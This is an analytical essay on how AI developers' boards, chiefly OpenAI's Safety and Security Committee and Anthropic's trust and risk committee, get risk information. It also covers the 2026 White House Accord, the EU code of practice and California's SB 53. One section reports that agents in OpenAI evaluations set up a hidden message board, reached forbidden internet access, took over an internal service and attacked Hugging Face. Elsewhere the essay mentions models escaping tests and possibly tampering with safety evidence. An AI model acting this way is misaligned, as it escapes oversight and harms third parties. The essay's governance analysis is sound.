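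One reason may be that OpenAI could partly decide what the "Critical" classification would require. Not For Private Gain criticizes the Preparedness Framework for not specifying safeguards for a model at that level, which left OpenAI to improvise them. OpenAI paused some work as Astra approached the threshold and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Severe, automatic consequences for crossing a threshold protect the public better, but they give staff more reason to find a score just below it, such as 49%. Making the consequences flexible makes it easier for staff to report honestly but weakens that protection.

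A risk committee can reduce the temptation by asking how far a model was from the threshold and which results staff excluded after seeing the score. The committee can't learn either if staff report only that the model was below the threshold.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, but people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's report, on 8 May an agent in a training run needed the internet to complete its task. It tried and failed to get access through an internal service that supplied the agents with software. Four days later another agent used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

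By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. Around then, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. But the company trained the model that would later lead the attack while agents could still use both.

On 26 June, agents in a hacking evaluation took control of the internal service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

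That judgement looks bad now, but someone could have had understandable reasons for it. The agents were supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking may have suggested that the test was working. Stopping would also certainly have caused a delay, while the danger was uncertain and nobody outside the company had complained.

The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. The next day responders found that the agents had taken control of it, and OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and rebuilt it. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or realise how much it mattered. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

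Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the following day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff investigating the alert on 20 July found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack, which had ended a week earlier.

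Each group at OpenAI dealt with the part of the problem it could see. The team in May saw agents breaking rules, the on-call staff in June saw an alert during a hacking test, and the responders in July saw a broken service and repaired it. But they didn't connect the three events and tell someone with the authority to stop the evaluations for good. OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

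There is little independent evidence on this point. Wijk and colleagues mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July because OpenAI had set that scope, as Greenblatt (2026) explained in a blog post. They did not examine the signs in May or how OpenAI handled its own investigation, so the account of who knew what comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, also complains that OpenAI's report contains almost none of the employees' reasoning in their own words. The report states what the on-call staff decided on 27 June but does not explain why.

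Some executives had received a more general warning. Two employees emailed them months before the attack to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. *The New York Times* saw the messages and reported that executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would be ready on time. OpenAI says that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. (The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

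Outsiders could also have overestimated how closely OpenAI was monitoring its models. On 26 June, the day agents took control of the internal service, METR described OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of AI as a good sign. *Not For Private Gain*, however, quotes OpenAI's admission that the monitors that read models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". METR's statement could be accurate and still mislead readers about monitoring in the part of the company where the danger was.

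### What OpenAI changed, and what its board knew

OpenAI's monitors should now notify staff within about 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. On 27 June the responders knew that the alert was real, so had this rule been in place, they should have stopped the evaluation. OpenAI is also writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who can decide to stop a test.

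OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked this. In September, OpenAI revealed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. But it then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own researchers' concerns. In that case, at least, a warning from staff seems to have reached the people who could act on it.

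The new rules mostly concern staff and executives. The directors with the most responsibility here sit on the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety and security across OpenAI and can delay a model's release. The public doesn't yet know what the SSC was told before the attack, including whether anyone informed it about the agents' earlier escapes. Either the warnings stopped somewhere below the board, or the directors knew that agents were escaping and the evaluations continued anyway.

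California's attorney general sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

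Three former safety employees, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, have written directly to the SSC, but only after OpenAI dismissed them around the beginning of October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the SSC and the SAG that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact during the investigation, says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies, and has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the attack.

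OpenAI has not published its specific reasons for the dismissals, so outsiders can't judge who is right. But an OpenAI researcher who finds something alarming in a run log will probably think about them before deciding whether to tell anyone beyond their manager.

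## How do the boards of AI developers get their risk information?

The committee that the three dismissed employees wrote to did not exist in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic now both have board safety committees. OpenAI's committee, the SSC, has strong formal powers, but its part-time members seem to have little help. Anthropic's committee has only two members, and the company relies more on its published risk reports and on a trust that chooses most of the company's directors.

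### OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors put heavy pressure on the company, and four days later Altman was set to return. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that people still dispute the exact reasons for the dismissal.

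An independent review later concluded that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. That may well describe their motives, but the two are hard to separate, because directors who can't trust their chief executive on other subjects can't rely on his safety briefings either, even if those briefings are accurate.

OpenAI's directors tried to punish their chief executive for a lack of candour, and most of them lost their seats. Adams and Ferreira's model assumes that a board cannot simply punish this. Other chief executives might conclude that their own staff and investors would rescue them too. The directors might have done better with stronger evidence, because firing an executive for hiding a test report would be easier to defend to angry employees than firing one over a general loss of trust.

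Dismissal is also too drastic for most disagreements. A director who suspects that a safety report leaves something out needs a way to see more of the results, and perhaps to hold back one model in the meantime. OpenAI has since given the SSC some power to do both.

### The Safety and Security Committee becomes independent

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes. The nine members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five employees who ran research, security and parts of the company's safety work (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine therefore worked for the company they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

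The five employees must have been useful to the outside directors, because they knew what the tests had found and could explain it. But an employee who thought OpenAI was moving too fast would have had to tell the committee in front of Altman. The outside directors also could not easily hold an executive session, since most of the committee were managers or staff.

OpenAI reorganized its board's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it. The new committee had four members, none of whom worked for the company. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The others were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

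According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee also receives regular reports on tests of current and future models and on how OpenAI monitors models after release, and it has "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams.

Contact with those teams is the closest thing here to a bank CRO's direct access to the board, but its value depends on details missing from OpenAI's announcement. If executives choose the representatives and attend the meetings, the SSC, like Bank A's risk committee, will probably hear a view that everyone has already agreed on. But if Kolter can call any researcher who ran a test, he could find out that an agent had spent three runs looking for a way out of its test environment.

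A director who is a machine learning professor would at least know to ask for technical evidence and, unlike many independent directors at banks, can read it himself, but he still has to know what evidence exists.

### What two attorneys general secured

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it and can appoint or remove all its directors, although the foundation owns 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, several of which concern the SSC.

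The SSC is now a committee of the Foundation's board, and can require the for-profit company to reduce a risk or halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone acting for him decides whether a model is safe enough to release. So if a model scored 49% on a test with a threshold of 50%, Altman could approve it and the SSC could still stop it. The SSC is therefore less vulnerable than a published threshold to selective checking that moves a score just below the cutoff.

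When the for-profit company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained which decisions count. Suppose the company has to choose between releasing a model on Monday and testing it for another fortnight. The directors must ignore the lost sales if this is a safety decision, but can consider them if it is a decision about the launch schedule. The definition is presumably in a contract between the Foundation and the company, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

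Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reports that the agreements give him "full observation rights" at the for-profit board's meetings and access to the information that board gets about AI safety decisions. He can therefore hear executives explain a launch to the for-profit board and notice if they tell the SSC something different.

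Kolter's right to attend the for-profit board's meetings is limited as a source of risk information, because that board's papers come from the same executives who brief the Safety and Security Committee. If a warning never reached those executives, he could attend every meeting without hearing about it.

Kolter said in 2025 that the agreements largely confirmed powers the SSC already had. They mainly made those powers permanent, since OpenAI could previously have rewritten the committee's role without asking anyone outside the company. California's attorney general can now also complain if the company ignores the committee, and he seems willing to take OpenAI to court, judging by the lawsuit of November 2026.

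### Two formal delays and many questions

When O'Brien asked in 2025 whether the SSC had ever held up a release, Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the SSC had formally asked for a delay twice. He said that many other times it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model, and that nobody had pushed back.

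This is the best public evidence that the SSC has any effect, and it is fairly encouraging. Many risk committees have the right to object and never use it. The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, because they show how a committee can use its power to stop a release to get information. If executives cannot launch a model until Kolter has the data he asked for, they have a good reason to send it quickly and to include it from the start next time.

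In his testimony, however, Kolter did not say which models the SSC had delayed or for how long. A two-day delay for a missing appendix would be much weaker evidence of effective oversight than a two-month delay for a dangerous ability. The absence of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

All of the delays Kolter described concerned releases, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before there was a release to delay. A committee that reviews models mainly when they are about to be released will learn about such problems late, unless someone tells it sooner.

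### Who does the committee's work?

In a September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain argues that the SSC lacks the staff to use its powers properly. Its members are all part-time directors. The Foundation has hired people to make grants, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone oversees the company full time. The Foundation also had no chief executive.

Some arithmetic makes the problem clearer. Five directors who each gave the SSC one day a week would together do the work of one full-time employee. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, reading them would take

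70,000 × 10 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 194 hours,

or about 24 weeks for a director who worked on nothing else for eight hours a week. No director should read them all, but somebody who works for the committee ought to be able to read a sample and choose which ones. Otherwise the SSC depends on a selection made by the staff whose work it is checking.

The SSC may have help even though there is no public evidence of it. The agreements require the for-profit company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, under a contract that is not public. Employees on loan from the company would solve the shortage of time but not the problem of independence, because they would presumably return to their old managers afterwards.

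Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics more to cite when he testified in the Musk trial. A lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff who worked on AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, calling it a "grantmaking organization", and said that the for-profit company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. His answer accurately describes who does the research, but it leaves out the SSC, which is responsible for checking it.

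Critics also worry about who sits on the two boards. When Not For Private Gain wrote, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the for-profit board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that directors on both boards will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The two directors who joined in July 2026 both run companies that are large customers of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain considers a majority of the directors entangled in some way with OpenAI's business.

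This overlap may also have some benefits, based on Adams and Ferreira's argument. Executives may speak more freely to directors who share responsibility for the business, and those directors hear about launches and staffing long before a safety committee would. A mix of members who sit on both boards and members who don't seems a reasonable compromise, provided there is more than one outsider.

The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to find a second director, after Kolter, who would serve only on the Foundation's board, and Not For Private Gain complained that it had not yet done so. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC. He appears to meet the requirement because he is a non-voting observer on the for-profit board.

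Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem, and he evaluated AI models for the US government. He left OpenAI long enough ago to pass the three-year test that the Federal Reserve applies to the chair of a bank's risk committee. He probably still knows people there, who could tell him things that would never appear in a board paper.

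He kept a government post as an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, but will recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This sensibly avoids a conflict of interest, but presumably also means that he won't learn from government testers how OpenAI's models compare with those of other developers. That information would have been very useful to the SSC.

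The agreements also require the for-profit board to set up an audit and risk committee of independent directors. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that this committee exists. If it does, the two committees need to agree which of them is told about a security failure that is also a safety problem, such as an AI agent stealing passwords. Otherwise, each could assume that the other had dealt with it.

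OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, and it had not appeared by September. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose when the SSC has used its powers, what staff the committee has, and how OpenAI told the committee about the incidents that led up to the Hugging Face attack. The SSC is overseeing OpenAI's investigation of that attack, so it has the same difficulty as the Wells Fargo directors who investigated their own bank.

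### Anthropic's trust chooses most of the directors

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. Instead, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. Anthropic says the trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve when it began stress testing banks, joined in July 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Richard Fontaine, another trustee, is a national security expert. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and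 the four trustees' backgrounds support his view.

Whether this is a weakness depends on what the trust is for. Choosing a good director doesn't require being able to read an evaluation, and Bernanke probably knows as much as anyone about supervising institutions that resist supervision. But trustees who want to know whether their directors are asking the right questions need some information of their own. CNA reports that the trust advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, so the trustees must hear about at least some of those decisions, but they hear about them from the leaders they are advising.

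The trust also acts slowly and indirectly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the trustees thought he was hiding a danger, they could replace four directors, who could then dismiss him. The new directors would need time to find out what was happening and would have to ask Amodei's staff.

Anthropic's seven co-founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which gives them effective control over the other three directors, and they helped choose the first trustees. WXXI News' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that dissolving the trust would require the approval of all seven co-founders and of a majority of voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told its reporter that founders and employees could together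 neutralise the trust during a dispute over whether to delay a model.

The founders may never dissolve the trust, because getting seven people to agree is difficult and dissolving a trust that includes a former chair of the Federal Reserve would attract press coverage. But trustees who know it is possible still have some reason to avoid conflict, much like a bank's CRO whom the chief executive could dismiss.

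### Two directors on a safety and risk committee

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which covers its governance at length, on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. According to a Reuters article published by KSL, the board has a two-member safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell is an Anthropic executive. Narasimhan is the chief executive of Novartis, a drug company, and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. The trust appointed him, and Anthropic says his appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority of the board. Anthropic describes Liddell as a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and a former White House deputy chief of staff.

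Narasimhan's experience with drug regulation may be more relevant than it looks. Drug regulators expect a company to state what a trial will measure and what result would count as success before it sees the data. A researcher who removed six results after learning that they had pushed the total over a threshold would have to justify the removal in detail. AI developers have no such settled rule, and a director who has spent years working under one might ask for a similar one.

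But he also runs one of the world's largest drug companies, so he can't have much time to study Anthropic's models. Neither he nor Liddell comes from AI research, so the committee probably relies more than Kolter's does on other people to explain the results. Having only two members is another weakness, because if one misses a meeting, nobody is there to disagree with the other.

Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules and is exempt from some requirements for independent committees. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on its nominating and corporate governance committee. She therefore helps to pick the directors who will supervise her, although the trust's right to choose four of them limits her influence.

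### Risk reports that anyone can read

Directors at Anthropic can draw on published risk reports about the company's models, a source that bank directors lack. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing these reports regularly. They are supposed to cover what the models can do, how someone could misuse them, how well the safeguards work and how large the overall risk is, and to explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risk. The company removes some sensitive details before publication.

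A public report is harder to sanitise than a board paper. If the developer's staff count only escapes and bury the attempts in an appendix, a researcher at another organisation may read the appendix and write about it, and Narasimhan can then ask why nobody told him about the attempts. OpenAI also publishes long safety reports on its models, so this is a difference of degree. In both cases the developer's own staff decide what to include.

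Anthropic says that it also aims to have credible outside experts review its risk reports. For very advanced models, its policy goes further and promises a review by at least one person or organisation with no stake in the outcome. That reviewer could become the committee's best source of information if the findings go to the directors as well as to the managers who arranged the review.

The company's nearest equivalent to a CRO is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy. As with a bank's CRO, it is useful to know whether the officer can meet the committee without the chief executive and who controls the officer's pay and dismissal.

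Keeping up with the policy takes a lot of work. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Most of the changes may be improvements, but a director who learned the thresholds in January had to check whether they still applied in August.

Anthropic watches for the point at which AI starts to speed up AI research dramatically. Roughly, it will consider that point reached if progress is twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work, and if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. WXXI News reports that METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI tools.

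These may not be the same thing, since METR could have used a different baseline or measured progress differently. The policy also leaves the decision to Anthropic. But a director who had read both documents would need no technical training or help from management to think of asking the company whether it has crossed the threshold and, if not, which condition it has yet to meet.

### Limits of Anthropic's own evidence

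A draft of Anthropic's prospectus said that its models' possible awareness of being evaluated significantly limits the company's ability to assess their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy also considers AI systems that do much of the research behind a safety assessment and could tamper with the evidence. A board could therefore receive a wrong report even if everyone who prepared it and passed it on was honest.

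About 80 of the 261 main pages in Anthropic's draft prospectus covered risks, compared with about 38 of 277 pages when SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares in June. Page counts are a poor guide to what a board knows, because lawyers list risks partly to protect a company from lawsuits. But investors can sue directors over serious misstatements in a prospectus, so Anthropic's directors had a personal reason to read those 80 pages and ask whether they were true.

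Going public may also make bad news more expensive for the people who would have to report it. WXXI News puts the combined shareholdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. If the delay of an important model cut the share price by 5%, they would lose

$232 billion × 0.05 = $11.6 billion.

Each researcher would bear only a tiny part of the loss from a delay, but would know that every colleague was losing money too. A safety researcher with most of their savings in Anthropic shares would have the kind of conflict of interest that the Federal Reserve's rule on chief risk officers' pay tries to prevent. But a disaster would hurt the share price much more than a delay, so employees who think long term have a reason to speak up.

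### Who can stop a release at Anthropic?

Anthropic once described its board as the third line in the three lines model, responsible for approving major decisions such as the release of a new frontier model. This was an odd use of the term, which normally refers to internal auditors. If the board itself is the third line, directors have nobody to pull and check files for them.

The prospectus is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. The directors could presumably still step in, but they would first have to find out that there was something to object to, whereas a committee that must approve every release routinely sees the test results.

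In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos after tests showed how good the model was at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In June it released a related model, Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards. Stavros Gadinis, who directs a centre for law and business at the University of California, Berkeley, credits the delay to agreement between the trust and the founders, but notes that they thought they were ahead of their rivals at the time.

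That was a fairly easy test of the system, because the trust and the founders wanted the same thing and waiting may not have hurt the company much. On 19 November, the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure and would take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe. A harder test would come if Anthropic were behind its competitors, its share price were falling and the safety and risk committee wanted another month.

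### The committees compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board | Safety and risk committee of the company's board | Not checked |
| Chair | Zico Kolter | Not checked (may be public) | Not checked |
| Independence | No executives since September 2024. Kolter and Christiano have no seat on the for-profit board. | Two members, neither an Anthropic executive. The trust appointed Narasimhan. | Not checked |
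| Who reports to it | Company leaders, with some contact with safety and security staff. What they told it before the Hugging Face attack is undisclosed. | Not checked (may be public) | Not checked |
| Own staff | Undisclosed. Critics found no evidence of any. | Not checked (may be public) | Not checked |
| Power to stop a release | Yes. It has formally requested two delays. | Unclear. Frazier recalled no explicit rule that release decisions go to the board. | Not checked |

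## What do laws and agreements require of AI developers' boards?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have promised the White House that an independent committee of directors will oversee how they control their AI models. No law requires them to keep that promise. Some AI developers have legal duties in the European Union and California, but only the EU's code of practice describes anything like a bank's risk committee and chief risk officer.

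### The White House Accord's four layers

President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The executives were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of five other companies: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments.

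The text fits on one page, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
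2. An internal team checks that the controls are working as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It ensures that the company fixes any problems they identify.

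The fourth layer could be quite useful because the committee would hear from several groups of people about the same controls. Wells Fargo's risk committee had only the managers' figure of 230 dismissals and nothing to compare it with. Suppose an AI developer's staff report that monitors cover all of its testing, while the auditor reports that the monitors were off during hacking tests. A part-time director could see that these reports conflict without any technical training.

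The second and third layers, the internal team and the auditor, check only whether the controls are working "as intended", not whether the model is safe. In the invented example, the developer's agent looked for a way out in three test runs, but the scoring program was supposed to count escapes and correctly counted none. An auditor could confirm that the program worked perfectly without mentioning the three searches. At a bank, the CRO's department would be expected to object that the company was counting the wrong thing, but the Accord has no equivalent of a CRO.

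The monitoring promise also covers only "training and deployment". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which is arguably neither. The separate promise to prevent unintended hacking would probably apply, but a company that wanted to monitor its evaluations less closely could argue that the monitoring promise doesn't cover them.

### What the Accord leaves open

The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the Accord sets no penalties and assigns no government agency to check whether companies comply.

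The Accord also doesn't define an independent committee. The Federal Reserve at least bars anyone who has worked for a bank in the past three years from chairing that bank's risk committee. Even that rule wouldn't ensure independence at Meta, where the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so a director who had never worked for the company would still owe his or her seat to him.

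The external auditor raises a similar problem. A company can choose and pay its own, and the Accord sets no qualifications or testing methods and does not require anyone to publish the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is choosing between two auditors who charge the same fee. The strict one has a 50% chance of finding a problem that would delay the next model by a month, and the lenient one has a 10% chance. If a month's delay costs $300 million in sales, hiring the strict auditor has an extra expected cost of

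(0.50 − 0.10) × $300 million = $120 million.

Even an honest chief executive might prefer a lenient auditor because it seems more practical. Listed companies in the United States face the same temptation with their financial auditors, so the law makes the board's audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing those auditors. AI developers could give their safety committees the same responsibility without amending the Accord.

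It is also unclear how the reports should reach the committee. The Accord has no provision for a risk officer with direct access to the directors, or for executive sessions. A company could have the chief executive's staff condense the auditor's findings into two lines and still claim the committee had received a report. A director who wanted to prevent this could ask for the full report and half an hour alone with the auditor.

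The Accord also doesn't give the committee the power to stop a release. OpenAI's SSC has that power because of the company's agreements with two attorneys general. Elsewhere, if a fix will take six weeks and the launch is in two, the committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes the problem, but managers could promise to do so after the launch. The National Law Review notes that the Accord doesn't tell the committee what to do when an auditor finds something serious.

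The Accord could still have some legal force through Delaware's courts, at least for signatories incorporated there. Under *Caremark*, directors can be liable if they consciously ignore a clear warning, and a critical audit addressed to a board committee is a very clear one. Shareholders could also ask for the committee's minutes before suing. A company that takes the Accord seriously therefore exposes its directors to more legal risk than one that hires a lenient auditor.

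### The first deadlines

The Accord originally had no deadlines. In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, set up a working group on the Accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, co-leads the group. He previously chaired the SEC, which oversees the auditing of listed companies, so he should know the problem of auditors who depend on their clients.

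The task force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is building a system for companies to tell the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October.

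On 3 December, officials met representatives of the six companies and agreed some dates, which CNA (2026) quotes from the White House's statement.

| Date | What the companies are to do | How firmly they promised |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "Agreed" |
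| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | "Will aim" |

The promise about the board is the weakest of the four. It should also be the easiest to keep, especially for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have safety committees and would only need to schedule a meeting.

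The order of the dates is a little odd, because the companies are to hire auditors up to a month before they have the minimum standards the auditors would presumably use. An auditor hired on 31 December would have at most a month to examine a company's controls before the committee met, and some of those controls might be only a few days old. The first meetings will therefore probably show whether each company has a team, an auditor and a set of standards, but not whether any of them work.

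A committee with "compliance with the Accord" on its agenda could spend the whole meeting on the four layers and never discuss a particular model. Its members would do better to ask the auditor which tests he or she hasn't been allowed to see.

Clayton's task force gave itself 120 days from 15 October, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It will have less than two weeks to learn from any committee that meets on the last possible day.

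### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include a model helping someone build a biological weapon and people losing control of a model. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

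The safety chapter is the closest thing AI developers have to the bank rules on risk committees and CROs. Companies that sign it must divide up four kinds of responsibility, and the Commission will presume that they have done so properly if they follow this arrangement:

- **Oversight.** A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
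- **Ownership.** Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work. That person must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance.** Someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the company's risk management is adequate and tells the board or the independent body. Outside auditors help where appropriate.

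This is roughly the three lines model with a board committee above it. Unlike the Accord, the code includes an executive who monitors the risk and isn't responsible for the product. It also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, computing power and information. A monitoring team that needs 300 more test runs can therefore cite this requirement if the research department says all the computers are busy.

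However, the code leaves a lot to each company. The arrangement is an example, and a company can divide the responsibilities differently if that suits its structure. The board must receive the assurance report, but the code does not give the risk officer the right to meet directors without the chief executive present, or give the board control over that officer's dismissal.

Signing the code is voluntary, so breaking it is not in itself an offence. A company that doesn't follow it must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The Act is binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. A fine that large should concern a board, although the company would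 pay it, not the directors.

### California's reports from staff to directors

The main duties in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices for making sure staff follow it, but the law doesn't require a risk committee or a CRO.

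The developer decides what those practices are and must then follow them. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a promise that directors will receive "appropriate updates" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise that they will see every test result above a certain score. The penalty is also small, since a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

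SB 53 does more to inform directors through its whistleblower rules. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report internally that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. It must send the employee monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

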